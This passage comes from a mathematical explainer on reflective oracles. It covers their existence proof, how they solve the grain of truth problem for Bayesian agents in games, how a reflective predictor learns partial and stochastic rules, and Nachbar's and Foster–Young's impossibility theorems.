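The third condition takes the most care to check. If a sequence of evaluations converges to a number above the threshold p, then from some point on the evaluations are also above p, so the corresponding answers are all 1 and their limit is 1. The same argument works below p, and at p itself the rules allow any answer. The other rules involve only averages, which carry over to the limit. Wyeth noted in a comment on Fallenstein's post that checking this condition with sequences also requires a space with a suitable notion of distance. This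 space has one because the lists are countable, and the proof by Wyeth and colleagues includes this step.

The contrary program shows why the proof needs randomisation at the threshold. Its consistency map takes the probability r that the oracle answers 1 and returns the answers consistent with it. If r is below 1/2, the program outputs A more than half the time, so the only consistent answer is 1. If r is above 1/2, the only consistent answer is 0. The map's graph therefore stays at 1 up to the midpoint and then drops to 0. A fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal, and without randomisation at r = 1/2 there is no such place.

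Allowing both 0 and 1 at the midpoint would give the map a closed graph, but the set {0, 1} isn't convex because it leaves out the values in between. Kakutani's theorem wouldn't apply, and there would still be no fixed point. If the oracle may answer at random, the graph at the midpoint includes the whole segment from 0 to 1, which is convex. The diagonal crosses this segment at 1/2, which is the fixed point.

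### Small oracles and Nash equilibria

The general proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano give a more elementary proof that does. They assume that the programs in these queries always halt with output 0 or 1, call the oracle only on queries in the set, and make at most B calls each. They then build a game in which each query has a main player, who chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives the player utility p, the query's threshold, and choosing 1 gives an expected utility equal to the probability that the program outputs 1. In a Nash equilibrium, each main player therefore follows the rules for a reflective oracle: the player chooses 1 if that probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and may randomise if they are equal.

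A program may make the same query several times and needs an independent answer each time. For each main player, the construction therefore adds B copies and B auxiliary players, who play a variant of matching pennies against the copies. This forces each copy to randomise with the same probability as the main player. With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the contrary program alone needs three. Any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds the oracle's answers.

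Eisenstat shows that a fixed point theorem can also be recovered from reflective oracles. Let h be any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. A program can use an oracle to estimate its own probability q of outputting 1, then output 1 with probability h(q). Since q is its actual probability of outputting 1, q = h(q), so q is a fixed point of h. For example, if h(q) = 1 − q², the program outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.618. If h isn't computable, the oracle also has to supply information about h. Eisenstat says this is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because a generalisation of that theorem was used to prove that the oracle exists. But the result suggests that Fallenstein and colleagues didn't use a stronger tool than the problem needed.

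### How the definition developed

Fallenstein's first version, which grew out of discussions with Christiano, gave useful answers only about programs certain to halt whatever the oracle answered. The multibit version, from January 2015, removed this restriction by adding completion, and also allowed queries about whole strings of output. Fallenstein wanted to define a universal prior by picking a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and running it. Some of these programs loop, and no oracle can identify all the looping programs among those that use it, by the same argument that ruled out H. Completion makes filtering unnecessary because the oracle fills in any missing output.

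In July 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor presented versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that use reflective oracles. They stressed that no such oracles exist in the real world, so real systems will have to predict one another while uncertain about mathematical facts. In an August paper, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano applied reflective oracles to game theory. An agent with two actions can find the better one with a single oracle query, and the program that describes its world includes the other players.

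In 2016 Leike and colleagues used a looser definition for programs that output 0 or 1. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loops, their oracle may answer at random for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. A binary search can then end at different points on different runs, and the completed probability is the average of these endpoints. This works with two symbols because 0 gets the remaining probability. With three symbols, separate searches might give numbers that don't sum to 1; for a program that never halts, all three could be 1.

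Wyeth and colleagues, in a paper dated September 2024 and released in August 2025, therefore went back to a single crossing point for each symbol and required the crossing points to sum to 1. Their version works for any finite alphabet. They also added types, because an agent's program should output actions and an environment's program should output percepts. They use one oracle for all types, since separate oracles would each have to answer questions about programs that call the other. The oracle's numbers q sum to 1 within each type. If a program produces an output of the wrong type, the oracle treats it like a failure to halt and reassigns its probability to outputs of the right type. The existence proof stays almost the same.

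*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) defines a related device, the reflective universal inductor oracle. Programs use it to consult a universal predictor, whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that consult the same predictor. The paper proves that such an oracle also exists.

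## How do reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem?

If every agent can call the same reflective oracle, the policies computable with that oracle form a class with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable policy, a mixture that dominates the class, and a best response to any beliefs computable with the oracle. The proof below follows Wyeth and colleagues, who completed a solution that Leike and colleagues published in 2016.

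### The reflective class

For a fixed reflective oracle O, the reflective class consists of all policies that probabilistic programs can compute with access to O. Each program takes a history as input and outputs an action. If a program sometimes fails to halt, completion supplies the missing probability, so every program yields a proper policy.

Listing all programs and completing each one gives exactly the policies in the class. Every policy in the class is on the list, because completion does not change a program that is certain to output an action. The list contains no other policies, because another program can find the completed probabilities by binary search and choose actions with those probabilities. The ordinary computable policies have no such list, since no program can pick out the programs that always halt.

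Because the class is countable, a prior can give every policy in it positive weight. The class includes every computable policy, whichever reflective oracle we fix, because a program does not have to call the oracle. Computable changes to a policy also stay within the class. Examples are swapping the policy's heads and tails, or following it for a hundred steps and then switching to another member. The class of reflective environments works the same way, with programs that output percepts instead of actions.

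### From the game to the subjective environment

To plan, an agent needs the probability of each percept e after its own history h and action a. Suppose the game is computable and the other agents' policies all belong to the class. Write P(h a e) for the probability that the agent's history begins with h, a and e. This is a sum over everything the other agents could have done and seen in the meantime, where each term multiplies the game's probabilities by those of the policies. The agent's subjective environment is then

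σᵢ(e | h, a) = P(h a e) / P(h a).

The probabilities of the agent's own actions appear in every term of both sums, so they cancel. Suppose that in matching pennies A plays heads with probability 0.4 and B plays heads with probability 0.7. A plays heads and wins with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.7, the probability that A wins if it plays heads. Any other positive probability in place of 0.4 would give the same answer. The subjective environment therefore depends on the game and the other agents, but not on the agent's own policy.

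A program with the oracle can estimate these probabilities to any precision. The sums are finite because there are finitely many actions and percepts. The program finds the other agents' action probabilities by binary search, so the agents don't have to simulate each other. It gets rising lower bounds on the game's own probabilities by simulating the game on more and more sequences of coin tosses. Since the probabilities sum to 1, these lower bounds also give upper bounds. For example, if a win has probability at least 0.59 and a loss at least 0.40, a win has probability at most 0.60.

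### Finding a best response

An agent that can estimate its subjective environment can also estimate the value of each action by searching far enough ahead, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. But these estimates may not show which action is better. If two estimates agree to three decimal places, the true values may be equal or may differ in the tenth place. If they are equal, no amount of precision will prove it, so a program that waits for a difference may wait forever.

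The oracle solves this with one query. Call the two actions α and β, and their values V(h, α) and V(h, β). Wyeth and colleagues define a program T that outputs α with probability

½ · [V(h, α) − V(h, β) + 1]

and otherwise outputs β. T can do this because a program that can estimate a probability can also act with that probability. The formula gives more than 1/2 exactly when α is better. The agent therefore queries whether T outputs α with probability greater than 1/2, and plays α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0.

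If the values are 0.62 and 0.58, T outputs α with probability 0.52, and the oracle answers 1 with certainty, as it would even if the gap were only 10^(−30). If the values are equal, T outputs α with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal.

With more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far. The resulting policy is a best response, and it belongs to the class because a program computes it with the oracle. The policy may choose at random when actions tie. A deterministic best response also always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that programs typically can't compute it, even with the oracle.

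### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Agents that don't know one another's policies need beliefs that cover the whole class of policies. The obvious choice is a mixture that gives each policy π a positive weight w(π). This mixture must also belong to the class, because the agent has to estimate its probabilities to compute a best response.

If the weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate them, the mixture belongs to the class. But universal priors use weights such as 2^(−K), which sum to less than 1 and which a program can only approach from below. To choose an action a after a history h, a program would have to divide the probability that the mixture takes the actions in ha, given the percepts, by the same probability for h. As with Solomonoff's predictions, a program can approach both probabilities from below, but it can't, in general, approach their ratio from below.

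Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that uses its own description. After history h, Q tries to output action a with probability

Σ w(π) · π(h a) / Q̄(h), summed over all policies π in the class,

where Q̄(h) is the completed probability that Q itself takes the actions in h. Q obtains its own code, by the recursion theorem, and passes it to the oracle in a binary search, which gives Q̄(h) to any precision. Only the numerator remains uncertain, and Q can approach it from below, so it can approach the whole ratio from below.

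To choose an action from these bounds, Q draws a random number between 0 and 1. Each time the bound for an action rises, Q assigns that action a new piece of the interval, equal in length to the increase. Q outputs the action whose piece contains the random number. If no piece ever contains it, Q runs forever, and the oracle supplies the missing probability.

Completion never lowers a probability, so

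Q̄(h a) = Q̄(h) · Q̄(a | h) ≥ Q̄(h) · Σ w(π) · π(h a) / Q̄(h) = Σ w(π) · π(h a).

The denominator cancels, and the last sum is at least w(π) · π(h a) for any policy π, so Q's completed policy ζ dominates every policy in the class. The same inequality one step earlier keeps the sum of Q's target probabilities at most 1.

Suppose the only policies are "always heads" and "fair coin", each with weight 1/4. Q first outputs heads with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and tails with probability 1/8. If the oracle divides the missing half equally, the completed probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8. After one heads, the weighted sums are 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 for another heads and 1/16 for tails. Dividing these by 5/8, the completed probability of the first heads, gives 0.5 and 0.1, and an equal division of the missing 0.4 raises them to 0.7 and 0.3. The completed probability of two heads is 5/8 × 0.7 = 0.4375, which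 is above the minimum of 5/16 needed for dominance.

Programs with the oracle can estimate ζ, but the argument that Solomonoff's M is not estimable seems to show that no such ζ can exist. Let D be the program that asks the oracle whether ζ plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. D belongs to the class, so ζ must dominate it.

Whenever ζ's probability for heads is not exactly 1/2, D always takes the action to which ζ assigns the lower probability. This at least halves ζ's probability for the history, relative to D's. If D has weight 2^(−100), dominance allows this to happen at most 100 times on average. At every other step, ζ's probability for heads is 1/2, so D's query is a borderline case and D may act at random. There is no contradiction, for the same reason as with the contrary program.

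### Putting the steps together

Suppose every agent in a computable game believes that each of the others plays ζ. Because ζ belongs to the class, each agent can estimate the subjective environment it believes in, and the class contains a best response to that environment. ζ also dominates every policy in the class, including the best responses that the other agents play, so each agent's beliefs dominate its true subjective environment. For example, if an agent has two opponents whose policies each have weight 1/1,000 in ζ, its beliefs give every history at least a millionth of its true probability.

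This satisfies both conditions of the grain of truth property for every computable game and every positive set of weights that a program can approach from below. In a known repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play approaches that of an approximate equilibrium.

If the agents don't know the game, each can use a mixture over the class of reflective environments, which includes every subjective environment that can arise. The strong grain of truth property then requires the class of policies to contain Thompson sampling. The class contains it if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate them. If the weights sum to less than 1, the agent might fail to draw any environment. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the completed weights might not sum to 1.

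The solution has to avoid John Nachbar's impossibility theorem, which covers repeated games such as matching pennies. One of the theorem's conditions is that for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class does not meet this condition because it contains a policy that, at step t, asks the oracle whether the t-th program in the list plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the t-th program is deterministic, this policy is certain to disagree with it at step t. So every deterministic policy in the class at some point takes an action that this policy would never take.

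### Agents that know one another's policies

Reflective oracles also give a Nash equilibrium for agents that know one another's policies from the start. The definition of these policies looks circular, because each is a best response to the others.

The steps above amount to an algorithm that takes the programs for the game and for all the policies, and returns a program for agent i's best response. Wyeth and colleagues apply this algorithm to a single program N, which takes an agent's number along with the history. N does the following:

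1. It obtains its own code, and from this the code that each of the other agents runs, which is N with a different agent number.
2. It constructs the best response of agent i to those programs.
3. It runs that best response on the history and outputs the action.

N always reaches an action because it queries the oracle about the other agents' code. The policies it computes are therefore best responses to one another. They are optimal even after histories that never occur, so they form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that would be suboptimal to carry out.

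In a single round of matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play heads. A's program plays heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below, while B's program plays tails if p is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. If q were above 1/2, p would be 1, which would make q equal to 0. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0, which would make q equal to 1. So q must be exactly 1/2, and by similar reasoning so must p. Any reflective oracle therefore has to answer the programs' queries so that each plays heads with probability 1/2, even though neither program contains an instruction to toss a fair coin.

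### What the 2016 paper left unproved

Leike and colleagues constructed the class of reflective environments, showed that it contains its own Bayesian mixture, and proved that the oracle makes optimal policies computable. An agent with beliefs over this class can therefore give positive weight to worlds containing other agents of the same kind. They also stated the equilibrium theorem for informed agents, whose proof is in Leike's thesis, and a convergence theorem for Thompson samplers in unknown games.

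The 2016 paper addressed Kalai and Lehrer's original problem only by stating that their 1993 theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian agents in repeated games. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Jessica Taylor from the 2016 paper, this claim was neither correctly stated nor proved. The theorem requires each agent to hold separate beliefs about each opponent's policy. The 2016 paper had a class of environments, each of which combines the opponents and the game into a single hypothesis. It did not explicitly construct the matching class of policies or show that the theorem's conditions hold. It also said that all the agents must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

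The new paper supplies the class of policies and the dominant mixture ζ, and checks the conditions. The correction doesn't invalidate the 2016 convergence theorem for Thompson samplers, which the new paper proves again in a more general form.

### Learning part of a pattern

A predictor has an advantage when other hypotheses in its class can use its forecasts, even if no other agents are involved. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The even-numbered bits are easy to predict, but Solomonoff's guarantees do not apply because no computable hypothesis generates the whole sequence.

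The same problem arises in classification, for example when a system sees a series of images and tries to predict the label of each. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that Solomonoff's predictor M can fail to learn even the copying rule.

The proof uses strings after which M assigns a high probability to the output stopping. A procedure starts with the empty string and runs increasing approximations to M. Whenever the approximate probability of the current string followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n), the procedure appends the other bit. Each step excludes more than 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the procedure must end, at a string z whose two one-bit extensions each have probability at most 2^(−n).

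But z has a short description, namely this procedure and the number n, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). If n is 20 and takes 10 bits to describe, M gives z a probability of about 2^(−10) and its two extensions at most 2^(−19) in total, ignoring constant factors. M therefore assigns a probability of over 99% to no further bit following z. Joining suitable strings of this kind and doubling every bit gives a sequence that obeys the copying rule, but M's probability for the correct even bit on this sequence keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount.

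Solomonoff's rescaling helps because the lost probability does not go to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 for every partial rule that an always-halting program can compute. They leave open whether this result extends to rules that give only probabilities, and how fast the predictor learns.

In November 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov largely answered the question about speed in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. They also noted that the 2011 proof relies on a result from a private communication, and that they could find no public version of it. Their own proof covers the always-halting rules. The error at each predicted bit is the probability that the rescaled predictor gives to the wrong value. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the bound for a rule with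 a k-bit program is proportional to k⁴ · 4^k, and they do not know whether a much smaller bound is possible. The sum of the errors themselves can be infinite, even for the copying rule.

Suppose each even bit of a sequence records whether the sun rose that day, with 0 for yes, and the odd bits come from an unrelated source. For some choices of the odd bits, the probability the predictor assigns to the sun not rising next shrinks to zero, but so slowly that these probabilities have an infinite sum. The product of its probabilities for all future sunrises is then 0, however many it has already seen. Such choices are rare, in that every computable probability distribution gives them a total probability of zero.

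### The comparison argument

Kusum shows that the reflective predictor ξ, the counterpart of ζ for bit sequences, learns partial rules much more easily. ξ belongs to the class of reflective hypotheses and dominates every hypothesis in it.

The proof compares ξ with a rival hypothesis ν. Where the rule gives a prediction, ν follows the rule. Everywhere else, ν copies the forecasts of ξ. A program with the oracle can estimate those forecasts, so ν belongs to the reflective class and

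ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−(K + C)) · ν(x) for every string x,

where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its bits. Wherever ν copies ξ, the forecasts are equal and cancel when we divide one product by the other. The unpredictable bits therefore have no effect on the comparison, and only the bits covered by the rule remain.

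For the copying rule, ν gives every even bit probability 1, so the product of ξ's probabilities for the correct even bits is always at least 2^(−(K + C)). As in Solomonoff's mistake bound, ξ therefore gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most K + C times. The same inequality limits the sum of all the errors to (K + C) · ln 2. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for this kind of bound, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov ruled it out for the ordinary predictor.

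The argument fails for the ordinary predictor because its forecasts are only limit-computable. A rival that copied them would generally not be among the hypotheses the predictor mixes, so dominance would not apply to it.

### Rules that give probabilities

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only narrow down the probability that the next bit is 1. After each history x, the rule gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on this probability. Where it makes no prediction, the bounds are 0 and 1. For a definite prediction, both bounds are 0 or both are 1. For a rule such as "this label is correct 90% of the time", the bounds are equal and lie between 0 and 1.

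The rival now moves each forecast of ξ to the nearest point between the bounds. Let d be the distance it has to move the forecast at a given step. If the true probabilities always lie within the bounds, then

2 · E[Σ d²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where E is the expected value under the true distribution, the sum runs over all time steps, and K is now the length of the shortest program for both bounds. The true distribution does not have to be computable.

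Suppose that ξ forecasts 0.3, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6. The rival forecasts 0.5, so d is 0.2. The expected logarithm of the rival's gain over ξ at this step is

0.6 · ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 · ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.172.

In general, the expected gain is at least 2d², which is 0.08 here. Dominance limits the total gain to (K + C) · ln 2, and the theorem follows. For example, if K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the bounds by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470 over the infinite sequence.

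The distance between the forecasts and the bounds therefore converges to zero with probability 1. In particular, the reflective predictor learns stochastic partial rules. Kusum's proof answers the reflective version of the question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, but it does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor. A similar bound holds for events about the next m bits, for any fixed m.

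Vanessa Kosoy had already proved a convergence theorem for a wider range of incomplete models in 2017. Kosoy constructed a forecaster to do so, whereas Kusum's theorem applies to the universal predictor itself and bounds its total error.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A Bayesian predictor normally assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but this guarantees little if its beliefs are wrong. Kusum proves a form of calibration for ξ that holds on every individual sequence.

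Let p be the forecast probability of a 1 at some step, x the bit that follows, and w a computable function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of x − p converges to zero. To test forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, the weights should be positive only in that range and fade to zero near its ends, because a program that can only approximate a forecast may be unable to determine which side of a sharp boundary the forecast is on. This convergence implies that the weighted frequency of 1s ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it.

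The proof again uses a rival that belongs to the class. This rival multiplies ξ's probability for the next bit x by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p),

where y is a fixed number between −1/2 and 1/2. It is in effect betting that ξ's forecasts are too low if y is positive, or too high if y is negative.

Suppose ξ kept forecasting 0.7 on occasions when 80% of the bits were 1s. With w(0.7) = 1 and y = 1/2, the average logarithm of the rival's gain would be

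0.8 · ln(1.15) + 0.2 · ln(0.65) ≈ 0.026.

After 1,000 such forecasts, the rival would have assigned the sequence more than 100 billion times the probability that ξ did. Dominance sets a fixed limit on this ratio, so the discrepancy can't continue indefinitely.

This guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each forecast and then chooses the less likely bit. The adversary outputs a 1 whenever ξ gives 1 a probability well below 1/2, and a 0 whenever that probability is well above 1/2. Since ξ can't keep making such errors, its forecasts against this adversary must converge to 1/2.

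### Recovering the class from one predictor

Any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Kusum also asks whether, conversely, a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from a predictor's forecasts.

Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a predictor gives every finite string positive probability, and let b be an infinite sequence of bits that no program can compute from its forecasts. We can build a second predictor by changing the forecast after each of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, doubling the odds of a 1 if the corresponding bit of b is 1 and halving them if it is 0. No string begins with more than one of these histories, so the old and new probabilities of every string stay within a factor of 2 of each other. But comparing the old and new forecasts reveals the bits of b, so no program can compute the new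 forecasts from the old ones.

Kusum uses the same histories to construct a predictor that does contain the whole class. Each history in the list stores one number, the probability p that a particular hypothesis gives to a 1 after a particular string. The new predictor's forecast after that history is

1/3 + p/3,

and after all other histories its forecasts are the same as those of ξ. To recover p, one multiplies the stored forecast by 3 and subtracts 1. If p is 0.6, for example, the forecast is about 0.533.

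Changing a forecast in this way leaves each possible next bit with at least a third of its old probability, and at most one forecast changes along any sequence. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it, so it still dominates the class. It also belongs to the class, because a program with the oracle can estimate all its forecasts. The reflective class is then exactly the set of hypotheses that a program can compute from this one predictor. Up to a constant, the shortest description of a hypothesis in terms of the predictor's forecasts is as long as its shortest description as an oracle program.

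The theorem shows that some optimal predictor has this property, but Kusum built that predictor by storing the answers at chosen histories. We don't yet know whether the standard predictor ξ also has the property, or whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it. The example with hidden bits does not settle the second question, because its change to the forecasts may produce a predictor outside the reflective class.

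## Do agents that model one another end up in equilibrium?

Agents that model one another do reach approximate equilibrium under certain conditions. If they know which game they are repeating, Bayesian agents eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If they also have to learn the game, Bayesian agents may never reach approximate equilibrium, but agents that use Thompson sampling will. Both results assume that all the agents use the same reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify as a model of people.

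### Bayesian agents in a known game

The first theorem is Kalai and Lehrer's, except that the grain of truth is proved instead of assumed. As before, the agents repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. The game must be computable, and a program must be able to estimate the total weight the discount function gives to rewards after any step. Each agent believes that each of the others independently follows the dominant mixture ζ, and uses the oracle to play a best response to that belief. Then, for any ε > 0, the agents eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with probability 1.

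In matching pennies, if the agents care little about later rounds, they end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never has a reason to randomise. It takes whichever action looks better, and if both look equally good, it can take either.

### Where the randomness comes from

Suppose agent A wins if the coins match and thinks B will play heads with probability q. If A cares only about the current round, heads is worth q to it and tails 1 − q. At q = 0.5001, heads is better by 0.0002, so A plays heads with certainty. A can randomise only if q is exactly 1/2.

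Once the agents' forecasts are accurate, such exact ties must occur, for the same reason as when agents know one another's policies. If A were certain to play heads, B's forecast would be accurate enough to make B certain to play tails. A would forecast that and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that A plays heads. So both agents must forecast exactly 1/2, even if their forecasts are only roughly right.

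An exact tie seems an unlikely coincidence, but the oracle has enough freedom to produce it. Wyeth and colleagues point to completion. A's forecast is an average over the policies in ζ, and some of those come from programs that never output an action, so the oracle can complete them however it likes. If such a program has 20% of the weight and the other policies together give heads a probability of 0.6, the forecast is

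0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q′,

where q′ is the program's completed probability of heads. The forecast is exactly 1/2 if q′ is 0.1.

B's own program provides another adjustable probability, because B also chooses by querying the oracle and the oracle may answer at random when B is indifferent. Suppose that B's program has 90% of the weight in A's beliefs, and that the rest again give heads a probability of 0.6. A is then indifferent if B plays heads with a probability r such that

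0.9 × r + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.5,

which gives r ≈ 0.489. The oracle sets A's probability in the same way, so that B is also indifferent. As each agent becomes more certain of the other's program, r approaches 1/2.

Early in the game, there may be no tie between heads and tails for A. If A gives B's program only 10% of the weight and the other programs give heads a probability of 0.6, A's forecast for heads is at least 0.54 whatever B does, so A plays heads for certain. The agents then have to learn more about each other before they can reach equilibrium.

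### Bayesian agents in an unknown game

The result fails if the agents don't know the game, even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing the game or even that there is another player. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always plays heads, so agent 1 wins two rounds in three. Agent 1 could win every round by switching to always playing heads, and agent 2 could do so by switching to repeating tails, tails, heads.

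Neither agent changes its policy, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any departure from that policy probably leads to reward 0 forever. Agent 2 wins every third round, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value never falls below about 0.30, which is enough to keep it from risking a departure.

If agent 2 knew the payoffs of matching pennies, it would not settle for winning one round in three. It would know that it could win half the rounds on average by tossing a fair coin, whatever the other agent did. This would be true even if it held strange beliefs about how its opponent would react to a change of policy.

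### Thompson sampling in an unknown game

Thompson samplers avoid this failure because they sometimes act on hypotheses that they consider improbable. The second convergence theorem has three assumptions:

1. A program with access to the oracle can compute the game.
2. Programs with access to the same oracle can compute all the agents' policies.
3. Each policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in the class of reflective environments, so that in every such environment the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero.

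Then for every ε greater than 0, the probability that an agent's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the agents don't have to see one another's actions. An agent's hypotheses describe its whole environment, so it can also learn that the other agents are colluding, which the independent beliefs in the first theorem don't allow for.

The proof starts from the fact that the game and the other agents' policies together form an environment in the reflective class. By the third assumption, the expected gap therefore goes to zero. Since the gap is never negative, the probability that it is at least ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001 and ε is 0.05, the probability that an agent fails to play an ε-best response is at most 2%. With two such agents, the probability that at least one fails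 is at most 4%. If neither fails, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

This convergence is weaker than in the known game, where the agents eventually reach near-equilibrium play and stay there. In this case, an agent may keep lapsing from such play forever, as long as the lapses become less and less likely.

The 2016 theorem shows that Thompson sampling satisfies the third assumption. It satisfies the second if the prior weights sum to 1, a program with the oracle can estimate them, and a program can estimate the discount function's remaining weight. Wyeth and colleagues also show that, with a suitable oracle, these policies are limit-computable, so there are limit-computable policies that converge in this sense in every computable game.

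### Weights that don't sum to 1

The requirement on the prior rules out the usual universal weights, 2^(−K). They sum to less than 1, so a Thompson sampler that uses them may fail to draw an environment.

Dividing each weight by the total would solve this, but a program can only approach the total from below, so its estimate of the quotient may fall as well as rise. Completing each weight separately fails because the results need not sum to 1. The oracle might raise two weights of 1/4 to 0.9 and 0.8. Completing the mixture as a whole, as in the construction of ζ, doesn't help either, because Thompson sampling draws a particular environment and so needs the separate weights.

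Wyeth and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. It affects which priors allow convergence more than whether convergence is possible. One can list all programs in order of length and give the n-th a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights sum to exactly 1 and are easy to compute. Shorter programs still get more weight, and a program of L bits gets at least 2^(−2L − 2). However, this prior lacks the extra weight that Kolmogorov complexity gives to a long program with a short description.

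### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Before reflective oracles, two impossibility theorems had suggested that results like these were out of reach. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games no beliefs satisfy a set of conditions that seem reasonable for agents learning about one another. In the form that Wyeth and colleagues use, there are four conditions on a class of policies:

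- **Learnability:** whichever policies from the class the agents follow, each learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** the class contains an ε-best response to each agent's beliefs, for some small ε.

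The theorem covers games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and an agent loses by being predictable. An agent that has to commit to heads or tails in advance can guarantee only a payoff of 0, whereas one that randomises can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2.

The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Consistency implies that the class contains a nearly optimal policy for A. Purity implies that it also contains a deterministic policy g that takes only actions to which the first policy gives a substantial probability. Those actions must be nearly optimal too, or the first policy would lose too much by taking them, so g is also nearly optimal given A's beliefs. Caution and symmetry imply that the class contains a policy for B that always plays the opposite of g. Norman (2022), following Nachbar, calls this policy the "evil twin" of g in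 *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. By learnability, A learns to predict the evil twin when g plays against it. A then expects to lose every round with g, which contradicts g being nearly optimal.

A familiar example of the conflict is an agent that believes its opponent chooses each action with the same unknown probabilities in every round. According to the survey *Belief Learning*, this is equivalent to fictitious play, a rule from 1951 that forecasts an opponent's next action from the frequencies of its past actions. The agent can learn any opponent whose probabilities are fixed, but its own aren't, because it plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Allowing for more memory doesn't resolve the conflict, because if each agent believes that the other remembers the last k rounds, its best response has to remember more than k.

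The result does not apply to the reflective class because that class violates purity. The diagonal policy described earlier, which at step t does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program, has no deterministic counterpart of the required kind.

This also explains why Nachbar's argument fails for the agents in matching pennies. Their best responses randomise when the two actions are exactly tied, and the class contains no deterministic best response to these beliefs. If it contained one, it would also contain a strategy that beats that response every time.

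Nachbar's theorem rules out a combination of properties, but *Belief Learning* stresses that it doesn't rule out convergence itself. Variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though they violate consistency. The survey also concludes that agents satisfying learnability and consistency must start with partly coordinated beliefs, because those beliefs exclude some policies that diversity would require. The reflective class is far more diverse than earlier examples, but its agents share an oracle, which determines in advance how every borderline query is resolved. Sharing an oracle seems to be a form of the same coordination.

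Norman weakens the theorem in another way. An agent only needs to be able to learn the policies that optimising agents would follow, not every policy in the class. Suppose two people want to meet and each chooses between two cafés every day. An evil twin who always goes to the other café hurts itself as much as its victim, so a rational agent needn't allow for it. Norman shows that agents can then learn to coordinate even with a uniform prior over all policies with a limited memory, if the limit is high enough and both agents know it. In matching pennies, however, the evil twin gains, so the conflict remains, at least for impatient agents.

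### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

The second theorem is a direct problem for the exact ties. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers agents that don't know each other's payoffs. In its example, two people play matching pennies for ice cream cones, milk shakes, Cokes and bags of chips instead of money. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other player does.

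Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if its liking for the four outcomes exactly satisfies

0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink Coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake).

If nature drew B's tastes from a continuous range, the probability that any given forecast leaves B indifferent is zero. There are finitely many histories of each length, and B makes one forecast after each, so the probability that B is ever indifferent is also zero. Rational agents that care only about the current round therefore never randomise, so, as before, they can't both predict well.

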